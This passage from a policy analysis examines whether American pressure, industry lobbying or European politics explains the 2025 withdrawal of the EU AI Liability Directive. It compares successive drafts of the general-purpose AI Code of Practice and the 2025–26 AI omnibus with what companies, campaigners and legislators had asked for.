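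All the main pressures were present by July, when the chairs finished the Code and the Commission promised to be lenient with companies in the first year. They were also all present by the time of the omnibus in November. The order of events therefore doesn't rule out any of the five explanations for what happened in either month.

### A liability law that had run into trouble

The AI Liability Directive is the hardest case because the Commission announced its withdrawal on the same day that Vance attacked European regulation. But the directive was a proposal about lawsuits, not a frontier safety rule, so even proof that Washington caused its withdrawal would not show that Washington weakened the Code.

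The proposal dates from September 2022. Someone who sues over harm caused by AI usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that this fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the system is opaque and the company holds the documents. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the proposal's two main remedies. If the claimant proved the other elements of the case, the court would presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Courts could also order companies to disclose technical documents, even before a lawsuit. National law would still decide what counted as fault.

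A September 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and turning it into a broader law on software. The directive might have made frontier developers more careful, but only through the risk of having to pay compensation for damage they caused.

The proposal had met resistance well before the American election. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest among governments from the start. By mid-2024, according to Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, several governments doubted the proposal's value, and Hungary, which was about to chair the Council, thought a common position unlikely in the near term. One reason was the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products and now covers software. In July, two technology associations,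 CCIA Europe and BSA, cited this overlap to argue that the AI proposal was probably unnecessary (Euronews, 2024).

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects written comments from 14 governments, dated 17 October. Czechia found it hard to judge whether the rules were needed without any experience of such cases, and worried that they would overshadow national rules more favourable to victims. Denmark wanted to restrict the directive to high-risk systems. Belgium thought it too complicated for victims given its benefits, and asked why people harmed by lower-risk systems should get less protection. These objections are mostly legal, and Belgium objected partly because the directive did too little.

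Several countries led by France questioned the whole rationale of the proposed AI Liability Directive, and its future hung "by a thread", according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive*. The regulatory news service MLex published that article on 24 October, 12 days before the US presidential election. France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal opponents at a Council meeting on 11 November, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*. Those three could not have blocked the directive alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. But Bertuzzi also reported that a large share of the member states saw no added value in it.

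On election day, DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) supported "the many member states who are questioning this proposal". DIGITALEUROPE represents both European and American technology companies, so its statement doesn't help to separate European lobbying from American lobbying.

Work on the directive had continued, though. In July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the Council a version updated to match the final AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, notes that Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing the work. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file in the Parliament's legal affairs committee, planned a final vote for February 2026. His counterpart in the consumer protection committee, Kosma Złotowski, had called the directive "premature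 and unnecessary" in January 2025. The earlier opposition explains why a new Commission might have wanted to drop the proposal, but less clearly why it did so in February 2025.

### The late addition

In the Euractiv report *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, Datta and Hartmann (2025) wrote that the Commission had added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of its work programme. They interpreted this as a way to look open to investment and show goodwill to the new US administration.

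They were right that the directive was added to the withdrawals. It is not among the 28 planned withdrawals in the leaked draft. The draft lists it as number 57 of the pending proposals, which were older proposals that the Commission wanted the Parliament and the Council to adopt as a priority. The draft has no date, and The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit organisation that posted it on 11 February, called it an early one. But it was probably not very old, because Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* described a draft with the same number of withdrawals only two issues before the agency's daily bulletin covered the final programme.

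The AI Liability Directive is number 32 of the 37 withdrawals in the final list, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* dates the list's publication to the evening of 11 February. The Commission thus went from treating the directive as a priority to abandoning it, apparently within a short time.

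Comparing the two lists makes this look less unusual. The draft had a note above the withdrawals: "Additional files under consideration will be added". The Commission then added 11 proposals and removed two. Nine of the additions dated from between 2008 and 2018 and covered subjects such as bonds backed by government debt and the taxation of interest payments. The other two were the liability directive and a 2023 regulation on standard-essential patents, which protect technology that products need to meet a common technical standard. Both had been on the pending list.

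The proposed patents regulation is a useful comparison because it had nothing to do with AI safety or liability. If the Commission dropped the directive as a gesture to Vance after his speech on AI, it had no obvious reason to drop the patents proposal too. A late decision to clear away disputed business regulation would explain both. The comparison isn't perfect, since some American patent owners also had reasons to want the patents regulation gone.

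The Commission gave the same reason for both withdrawals, "no foreseeable agreement", and promised to consider another proposal or approach. This was stock wording. The leaked draft already used it for a 2015 proposal on the euro area's representation at the International Monetary Fund, and the Commission used some version of "no foreseeable agreement" for 22 of the 37 withdrawals. The reason was at least plausible for the liability directive, given what governments had said in the autumn. It fits the patents regulation less well, because the Parliament had already adopted its position in February 2024.

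The programme listed 37 withdrawals, compared with six in the 2024 programme and one in the 2023 programme. The increase supports the competitiveness agenda as an explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the change because this was a new Commission's first programme. The Commission had inherited many old proposals and was choosing for the first time which to keep. That also made February 2025 a natural time to drop the directive, regardless of what Vance did that day.

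### Who wanted it gone

In the best report on the decision, *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote on the evening of the announcement that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully invested in defending it. If von der Leyen had offered Vance the withdrawal when they met in Paris, one would expect the push to have come from her office, so Bertuzzi's account counts somewhat against that version of events. But Bertuzzi doesn't say when Virkkunen began pushing for the withdrawal, and she may have had the American reaction in mind.

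Virkkunen denied that American pressure led to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. In a Financial Times interview reported by Gülen (2025), she attributed the withdrawal to the EU's wish to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that she gave the Parliament's legal affairs committee other reasons in April. She said that member states would have implemented a directive in different ways, and that she preferred regulations, which apply directly in every member state. She also wanted to put the AI Act fully into practice and simplify existing digital law before proposing anything new.

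These reasons are compatible, but the preference for regulations is an argument for replacing the directive with a stronger law, and she was not offering one. Her denial is weak evidence, since she would probably have made it whether or not it was true.

Her critics disagreed about whom to blame. Voss, who had spent years working for EU rules on AI liability, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the likely cause of the "sudden U-turn" was lobbying by large technology companies afraid of being held liable. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the Parliament, pointed to von der Leyen's meeting with Vance at the summit. He asked the Commission for documents about the withdrawal, and when it did not answer, he announced in July that he would sue. Neither man offered direct evidence about how the Commission made its decision.

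The Commission confirmed the withdrawal on 31 July 2025, after the six months in which the Parliament and governments could object, and it became official in October. Only some lawmakers and governments objected. In May, the consumer protection committee had even asked the Parliament to reject the proposal itself.

### What the coincidence is worth

Applying the likelihood ratio to this timing requires two explanations that cannot both be true. Suppose the American explanation is that the Commission would have kept the directive in February 2025 without actual or expected pressure from the Trump administration. The European explanation is then that it would have withdrawn the directive at that time anyway, because of opposition from governments and its own simplification programme.

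The shared date is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission was already finishing its work programme when the summit began, so Vance's speech did not determine when the programme would come out. The two events could easily have fallen on the same day whether the cause was American pressure or European politics. The change that needs explaining is the directive's move from the pending list to the withdrawals between the programme's draft and final version.

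We can assume, for illustration, that this late move was 60% likely if American pressure was the cause. It was not certain, because officials worried about Trump since November could have put the directive on the first list of withdrawals. It is harder to estimate how likely the late move was if European politics was the cause, but the other files on the list suggest three possible answers.

Ten of the 36 other withdrawals (28%) were late additions. If a late addition was about 30% likely on the European account, the ratio is 60/30, or 2. But only one of the 36, the patents regulation, had moved from the pending list, and counting only such moves gives about 3% and a ratio of 20. Most of the 36 were old or obsolete, though, and dropping them required no last-minute political decision, so recent and disputed proposals may be a better comparison. The patents regulation was added to the withdrawal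 list late, and a 2023 proposal on access to financial data, which the draft would have withdrawn as too burdensome, was removed from it. If late changes were that common for disputed proposals, the move might have been 50% likely on the European account, for a ratio of only 1.2.

Someone who initially gave the American account a 20% probability had odds of 0.25 (20% against 80%). A ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

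| Chance of the late move on the European account | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 23% | 55% |
| 30% | 2 | 18% | 33% | 67% |
| 3% | 20 | 69% | 83% | 95% |

The final probability for the American account ranges from 12% to 95%, depending on numbers that nobody can measure well. But the bottom row is the least convincing, because it compares a disputed recent proposal mainly with files that had been stalled for years. With ratios between 1.2 and 2, someone who already doubted the American account should still doubt it after seeing the coincidence, and someone who thought it as likely as not should find it a little more likely.

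The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. The French-led opposition was already strong in October 2024, which supports a low one. But the previous Commission had updated the proposal only a few months before, so something changed between July 2024 and February 2025, which supports a higher one. Trump's election falls in that period, but so do the governments' objections and the arrival of new commissioners.

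A dated version of the list from the days before the summit would be much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing. If the directive was already among the withdrawals before Vance and von der Leyen met, neither the meeting nor the speech can have caused the change. Verfassungsblog similarly concludes from the public evidence that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor.

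### What timing can rule out

The order of events is most useful for ruling out specific events as causes. The US Mission's April letter came too late to have caused the withdrawal announced in February. France had turned against the liability directive the previous October, before Vance's speech, and von der Leyen had adopted simplification as a priority in July 2024, before Trump's return.

Ruling out an actor as a cause is much harder than ruling out a particular event. The US government, American developers and European companies could all have influenced the rules through channels that left no public date, and officials could have reacted to threats they expected but had not received.

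The order of events also cannot show which of several existing causes mattered. By July 2025, the competitiveness agenda was more than two years old, the Trump administration had been in office for nearly six months, and companies and experts had been arguing over the Code since the previous autumn. Any of these, alone or together, could have led to a shorter safety chapter and to the omnibus four months later.

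## Changes to the code of practice compared with what each side asked for

The chairs' drafts of the Code are public, as are some of the papers that companies and campaigners wrote about them. Comparing them shows who got what they asked for and at which stage. The chairs also explained many of their decisions in notes in the drafts.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) came out in December 2024. Comments were due by 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March. It was about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the chairs had some time to revise it after Vance's speech. These are called the December draft and the March draft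 below.

### Discrimination moves off the mandatory list

The December draft listed five risks that every company signing the safety part of the Code would have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". On discrimination, the chairs were thinking of cases such as a biased model that passes its bias on to many products built with it.

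The March draft removed discrimination from that list. A company had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose such a risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. This was a conditional duty, but the company would decide whether the conditions applied, and critics called it optional. The chairs' summary, which Fortune quotes, also described these as risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

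Companies had to define at least one level of risk they would consider unacceptable for each risk on the mandatory list, so the move also meant they no longer had to do this for discrimination.

The chairs' stated reason was that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, identifies a legal argument behind the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, a risk that weaker models also pose is not systemic, even if an advanced model spreads it much further. This reading could easily exclude discrimination, because even simple software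 can discriminate when it sorts job applications.

CDT disputed both reasons. The Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the Act's protections against discrimination apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it, which would mean that discrimination can increase with a model's capabilities.

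The narrow reading of the definition is reasonable, but the chairs could have adopted it in December too. The December draft quoted the definition in full, and its first criterion for choosing systemic risks was that they be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs applied that criterion and still included discrimination among the mandatory risks. The law did not change between December and March, so the chairs must have changed their minds about how to apply it.

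Before Trump took office, the AI Office had also questioned whether the list belonged in the code. In a box in the December draft, it wrote that the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines", because systemic risk had to be defined the same way for all companies, including those that did not sign. But this reasoning applied to the whole list, so it doesn't explain why discrimination was removed and manipulation stayed.

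### The Google and Microsoft papers

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns for limits on lobbying, reported on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments about the December draft. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The March draft made almost exactly that change.

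The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, such as a trade association's template. It is not evidence that they influenced the chairs, because the companies would have been just as likely to use the same words if the chairs had ignored them. Finding the companies' wording in the Code would be evidence of influence, but the campaigners did not report that. The papers also went to governments, so the request could have reached the chairs only if the governments passed it on or the companies made it to the chairs separately. The companies likely did so, but the report does not document it.

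The match between the requests and the changes is more informative than the wording, though compromise during drafting can explain part of that match. The first draft had a single list of six systemic risks, and the chairs split the risks into two tiers in December, before Google and Microsoft wrote about that draft. Once a lower tier existed, moving a disputed risk into it was an easy compromise between keeping the risk and deleting it. Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar point as a criticism, arguing that the split gave lobbyists an opening.

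A compromise should give each side something, but the campaigners got nothing on this provision at that stage. In comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had asked the chairs to broaden the risk by removing the words "large-scale" and "illegal". The chairs kept both words in December and removed the whole item from the mandatory list in March.

The discrimination change is therefore moderate evidence that lobbying by US developers, rather than compromise during drafting, weakened the rules. It is also some evidence that the lobbying came from US developers rather than European companies, since the only companies publicly known to have requested the change at the time are American. It is little evidence of US government pressure, because Google and Microsoft had their own reasons for wanting the change, and the deadline for comments on the December draft passed while Joe Biden was still president.

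The chairs may also have found the companies' argument convincing on its merits. If several academics or civil society groups independently argued in the 336 submissions on the December draft that discrimination did not meet the legal definition, a drafting compromise would be a much more likely explanation for the change. Lobbying would be much more likely if only the large developers made that argument.

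### Other fundamental rights, and the legislators' objection

The two-tier system gave other risks to fundamental rights less weight from the start. In the December draft, companies would "commit to considering" privacy violations, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent when they looked for further systemic risks, but they did not have to treat any of these as systemic. The March draft listed them only for "potential consideration" and added the condition about high-impact capabilities. For these risks, the split into tiers therefore mattered more than the March changes, and the chairs made that split a month before Trump's inauguration.

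The strongest objection came from current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. In a letter to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025, which Fortune published, they argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks that the most important developers had to assess. They wrote that narrowing the law through a code of practice was "dangerous, undemocratic and creates legal uncertainty". They also warned that a developer with extreme political views could use its model to distort European elections if nobody required it to test for this.

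The letter carries some weight because its signatories knew what they had meant to agree. It doesn't settle the legal question, because the definition they agreed mentions fundamental rights but also requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatories also somewhat overstated their point about democracy. Harmful manipulation was still on the mandatory list in March, and in December the chairs had given large-scale election interference as an example of it.

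A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that it would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Schaake, one of the chairs, welcomed the lawmakers' suggestions for better wording. Benifei, the first signatory, met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and left hopeful that they would reverse the changes.

The final Code partly reversed the changes that legislators had opposed. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination is not among them. But a company must also search systematically for other systemic risks, and risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types it has to consider. The company then decides which of the risks it has found are systemic, so it can still conclude that discrimination by its model doesn't qualify.

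### Outside evaluation survives

Companies also wanted to make outside evaluation of their models voluntary, and here they mostly failed.

The December draft required signatories to have qualified outsiders carry out parts of the risk assessment before release. The requirement applied only to companies that lacked the expertise to do the assessment themselves or could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests.

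In a note to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs reported that some participants wanted stricter requirements for outside assessment, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Developers argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that outside assessment could turn into a system of official approval before release. The chairs compromised by specifying when a company needed an outside assessment and making clear that it could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

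Companies continued to oppose mandatory third-party assessments. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the December draft in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that these could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The March draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), instead committed signatories to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments" before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". CDT, which disliked most of that draft, considered this a stronger requirement but objected that the assessors would not have to check whether a company had overlooked a risk.

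Another unsigned paper in the same register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, again asked for outside assessment to be optional. It pointed out that the Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing. The chairs relied on the same passage for their view that outside assessment was appropriate in some cases.

The final text still requires independent evaluators, with exceptions for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed and for companies that search properly and find nobody qualified. The requirement is a little narrower than in the March draft, since it covers only evaluations of the model and not the whole risk assessment.

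In March, a month after Vance's speech, the chairs strengthened the external evaluation duty, which falls mostly on American companies. This is hard to reconcile with a general retreat under American pressure. It is weaker evidence against the influence of lobbying by US developers, who may have lost on external evaluation partly because they were concentrating on copyright. A non-profit representative involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

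### Copyright checks on other people's data

Developers get some of their training data by crawling the web, using their own programs to visit websites and copy the content. They also buy or download datasets that others have collected. Under the December draft, signatories would commit to "undertaking a copyright due diligence" when they acquired such a dataset under an agreement. For private datasets, they would make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier that it had complied with copyright law, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, they would examine random samples of the data.

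Google and Microsoft also objected to the copyright measures in their papers, arguing that developers would have to prove they had followed the rules, instead of rightsholders having to prove that they had not. The unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts".

In March the chairs reduced the measure to a promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough to keep this promise. The phrase "reasonable efforts" is poor evidence that the chairs copied the industry paper, which also uses it, because the December draft had already used it several times. The narrowing of the measure to one question matters more than the phrase. The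 law firm Slaughter and May's comparison, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, also describes the change as a limit on the scope of the commitment.

Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), the experts responsible for the copyright section, wrote that the March draft kept the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". That is true of much of the section, but it doesn't explain this change. A company that downloads a ready-made archive of pirated books could have failed the December test, but the March test would hardly apply to it, because robots.txt concerns crawling. The change may have had a legal reason, since the Act specifically mentions opt-outs and robots.txt is one way to express them. The chairs did not give that reason in their introduction.

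The chairs dropped even this check from the final Code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry, an Irish firm, noticed this gap.

Lobbying by US developers would explain this sequence well, but so would lobbying by European companies. European developers also need training data, and BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the Code. The deletion is therefore evidence of company lobbying rather than drafting compromise, but it doesn't show whether the lobbying came from American or European companies.

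### What rightsholders lost and gained

Rightsholders objected to several other changes in the March draft. In December the chairs had asked companies to keep their crawlers away from "widely known" piracy sites. In March they limited this to sites that European courts or public authorities had recognised as piracy sites. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a paper by the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen, argued that AI companies could therefore copy almost any book, film or game from a pirate site that no court had ruled on yet. It also objected to the new limit on complaints. The December draft had let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of particular works, while the March draft let them complain only about a company's failure to follow the Code.

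The European Writers' Council wanted a public list of every protected work used in training, but none of the drafts required one. The council's president of honour, Nina George, told Corporate Europe Observatory that without such a list, authors could not complain or check whether companies respected their opt-outs. The council also complained privately to Virkkunen that the procedure was rushed.

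Not every change to the copyright section favoured developers. The December draft had exempted small companies from the duty to accept complaints, and the March draft dropped that exemption. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called the new version a "mixed bag" in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and mainly criticised its lack of transparency.

The rules on model output became weaker, then stricter. The December draft committed developers of generative models to "best efforts to prevent an overfitting", which makes a model repeat its training material. The March draft required only reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final version requires technical safeguards to prevent such output. Rightsholders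 therefore regained at least what they had lost in March.

The December and March drafts both required companies to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms, although the March draft exempted open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly reported that this ban had become a promise of reasonable efforts. That promise replaced a separate measure on overfitting. The group's general claim that obligations became encouragements is correct for some provisions. For example, the December draft required companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, while the March draft only "encouraged" them to.

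### The chairs' other changes in March

These provisions were disputed, so they may not be typical. The notes in the March draft describe dozens of less prominent changes to the safety rules, and many of them have a technical explanation.

The chairs removed a duty to keep monitoring retired models because it seemed hard to carry out for models that anyone can download. They replaced a fixed six-month cycle of new tests with more flexible triggers to avoid unnecessary work. They also dropped the requirement that companies define risk levels on a common scale, since another part of the same measure let each company define the levels in its own way.

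Other changes made the rules stricter or more detailed. Companies had to describe at least one scenario for how each selected risk could lead to harm. They also had to choose points during training at which they would reassess the model. The tests they reported had to meet the standards of a major scientific journal or conference. However, the chairs eased the requirements for models derived from one that had already passed an assessment. They warned that too broad a definition could create "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism.

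The removal of the key performance indicators shows how hard it is to separate the causes. These were measures such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The industry paper on the December draft had said that they created perverse incentives. The chairs dropped all of them and wrote that several were vulnerable to gaming, meaning that a company could score well on them without making its model safer. The two reasons are nearly the same, and a researcher in favour of strict rules could have given either. In a count of successful requests, this would be a win for industry, but the chairs might well have made the change without lobbying.

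The notes support the view that much of the March revision came from compromise during drafting. But the chairs wrote them to defend their own work, and their repeated phrase "based on stakeholder feedback" doesn't identify the stakeholders.

### Requests that failed

The most informative failed request was to move harmful manipulation to the optional list. The unsigned paper on the March draft made this request, arguing that manipulation was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and that another part of the Act already covered it. The chairs had accepted nearly identical arguments about discrimination, but they rejected the request, and manipulation stayed on the mandatory list in the final text.

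The chairs kept manipulation even though companies disliked its inclusion, so they were not willing to drop every risk that companies opposed. They may have seen a real difference between manipulation and discrimination, since a more capable model is plausibly more persuasive, while even weak models discriminate. They may also have been unwilling to make another cut after the legislators' letter. Either way, the argument alone was not enough to get a risk removed, which makes it harder to attribute the discrimination change entirely to a legal test that the chairs applied consistently.

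Companies got more of what they wanted on publication. The industry paper on the December draft had called the transparency duties excessive. The March draft required companies to publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation", and the final Code kept a similar limit. CDT complained that this made secrecy the default.

Campaigners lost more often than companies on these disputed points, but they got a stronger rule on outside assessment in March and a partial return of fundamental rights to the Code in July. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the Code to protect people's access to reliable information, left the process in protest.

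### Before and after the American letter

The US Mission's letter of 25 April, which asked the Commission to drop the draft Code, came between the March draft and the final text, so comparing the two versions gives a rough test of the letter's effect. If the effect was large, the final text should be weaker than the March draft, especially where the rules burdened American developers.

| Provision | March draft | Final text | Change after the letter |
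|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and other rights risks | Assess if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Search for such risks, then decide which are systemic | Slightly stricter |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | None |
| Outside evaluation | Independent risk assessment before release, with exceptions | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Slightly weaker |
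| Data from third parties | Reasonable efforts to find out about robots.txt | No separate measure | Weaker |
| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts to reduce repeated infringement | Technical safeguards to prevent infringement | Stricter |

Only the measure on third-party data clearly moved toward what the letter asked for, and the chairs had already cut most of it in March. The change on discrimination, which drew the most criticism, also came before the letter. There is no sign that these provisions as a group were severely weakened after 25 April.

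The drop in the number of safety commitments is only weak evidence that the letter had an effect. The December draft had 19 commitments for models with systemic risk, the March draft had 16 and the final chapter has 10, so the largest cut came after the letter. But the chairs had already announced in March that they would simplify the text further, and they merged some commitments without dropping their content. Industry had also asked for such mergers in its paper on the March draft.

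The test has other weaknesses. Between March and July the chairs also received a last round of comments, the legislators' letter and renewed complaints from companies. American pressure could also have prevented improvements without producing visible cuts. Benifei expected in late March that the AI Office would undo the changes on fundamental rights, and the final text undid only some of them. The US letter might explain the difference, but so might the objections of Google and Microsoft or the chairs' own reading of the law. Benifei's prediction was also a politician's hopeful remark after one meeting, which is not a reliable guide to what the Code would otherwise have contained.

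## Changes in the 2025–26 AI omnibus compared with what each side asked for

The AI omnibus went through the EU's ordinary legislative process, so we can compare what each side wanted with two texts. The first is the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025. The second is the law that national governments and the Parliament then negotiated and adopted in June 2026. Their changes to the proposal helped some lobbies and disappointed others.

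### The proposal and the final law

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two Parliament committees adopted a joint report on 18 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The full Parliament voted for amendments on 26 March. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the list of products already covered by EU safety law. They reached a deal in May.

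The table compares the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) with the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Provision | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | Start six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
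| High-risk rules for AI in products | Start twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI output | Six extra months for systems already on the market | Four extra months, until 2 December 2026 |
| Registering systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with less information required |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
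| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed for all AI systems and models if necessary | Allowed only if strictly necessary |
| Systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office supervises them, with powers to be defined later | AI Office supervises them, with powers set out in the law |
| Machinery | Guidelines on how the AI Act and machinery law fit together | Mostly outside the AI Act, with matching rules to come in machinery law |
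| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules could have started before the final deadlines if the standards were ready. The law keeps only the deadlines, so companies get the longest delay the Commission had offered.

The Commission wanted to drop a registration duty, but the Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the Act, a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though customers use it in a high-risk area, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then register the system in an EU database.

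The omnibus kept the proposed help for mid-sized companies. The 2024 Act already gave small and medium-sized companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The omnibus extends much of this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business, but not to the largest developers.

### Which changes reach frontier developers

The omnibus makes one amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models, removing the Commission's power under the 2024 Act to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its conclusion, and developers can still rely on a code that passes. The amendment slightly reduces what the Commission could do with the Code in future, but it doesn't remove any of developers' duties.

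Preparations to enforce those duties continued. A separate regulation on how the Commission tests general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The omnibus affects frontier developers more through the finished products they also sell, such as chatbots. The Act requires providers of generative AI, such as OpenAI and Google, to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The omnibus gave systems released before 2 August 2026 four more months to comply, two fewer than the Commission had proposed, and gave newer systems no extra time.

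The AI Office becomes the only supervisor for most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. Companies may well prefer dealing with one regulator to dealing with one in each country. But the Office also gains the power to inspect a company's premises in the EU, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Commission had intended to define the Office's powers in a later act.

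Two other changes make the rules stricter. The ban on sexual deepfakes covers even image generators not intended to make them, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, or face fines. This duty starts only when the high-risk rules take effect.

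The wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias covers models as well as systems, so frontier developers benefit from it. They also benefit from the delay if they sell high-risk systems themselves. But overall, it is hard to call the omnibus a relaxation of the rules for frontier AI.

### The compute threshold

On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe, an American-backed technology association, complained in *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the Commission had missed an opportunity to raise "the outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. It also objected that the Commission had kept the wording that extends the Act's copyright provisions beyond the EU. The final law changes neither the threshold nor that wording.

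The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so raising it would not have exempted the most capable models. It would mainly have helped developers whose models use a lot of computing power but are behind the frontier, some of them possibly European. Draghi had also criticised the threshold in 2024. The fact that it was kept is therefore some evidence that neither US developer lobbying nor the competitiveness agenda influenced this provision.

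The Commission can still raise the threshold by delegated act, so leaving it out of the omnibus was not quite a refusal. CCIA also stopped asking for a higher threshold, at least in its main list of demands. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026) makes eight recommendations and does not mention the threshold. In it, CCIA urges legislators to make only targeted improvements so that the delay would pass before August 2026. CCIA may have given up on the threshold, or just considered it less urgent than the delay.

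Judged by those eight recommendations, CCIA did fairly badly. It got the fixed dates for the high-risk rules. It had some success with three others:

- more flexibility in testing high-risk systems, since outside bodies will do the testing, although the Commission appoints them;
- keeping the proposed changes on staff knowledge and sensitive data, which survived in narrower form;
- less overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law.

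CCIA's other four requests failed. It had asked for a twelve-month grace period for labelling that also covered new systems, for smaller companies' exemptions to be extended to companies of every size, for national authorities to recognise each other's decisions, and for regulators to have a formal duty to promote innovation.

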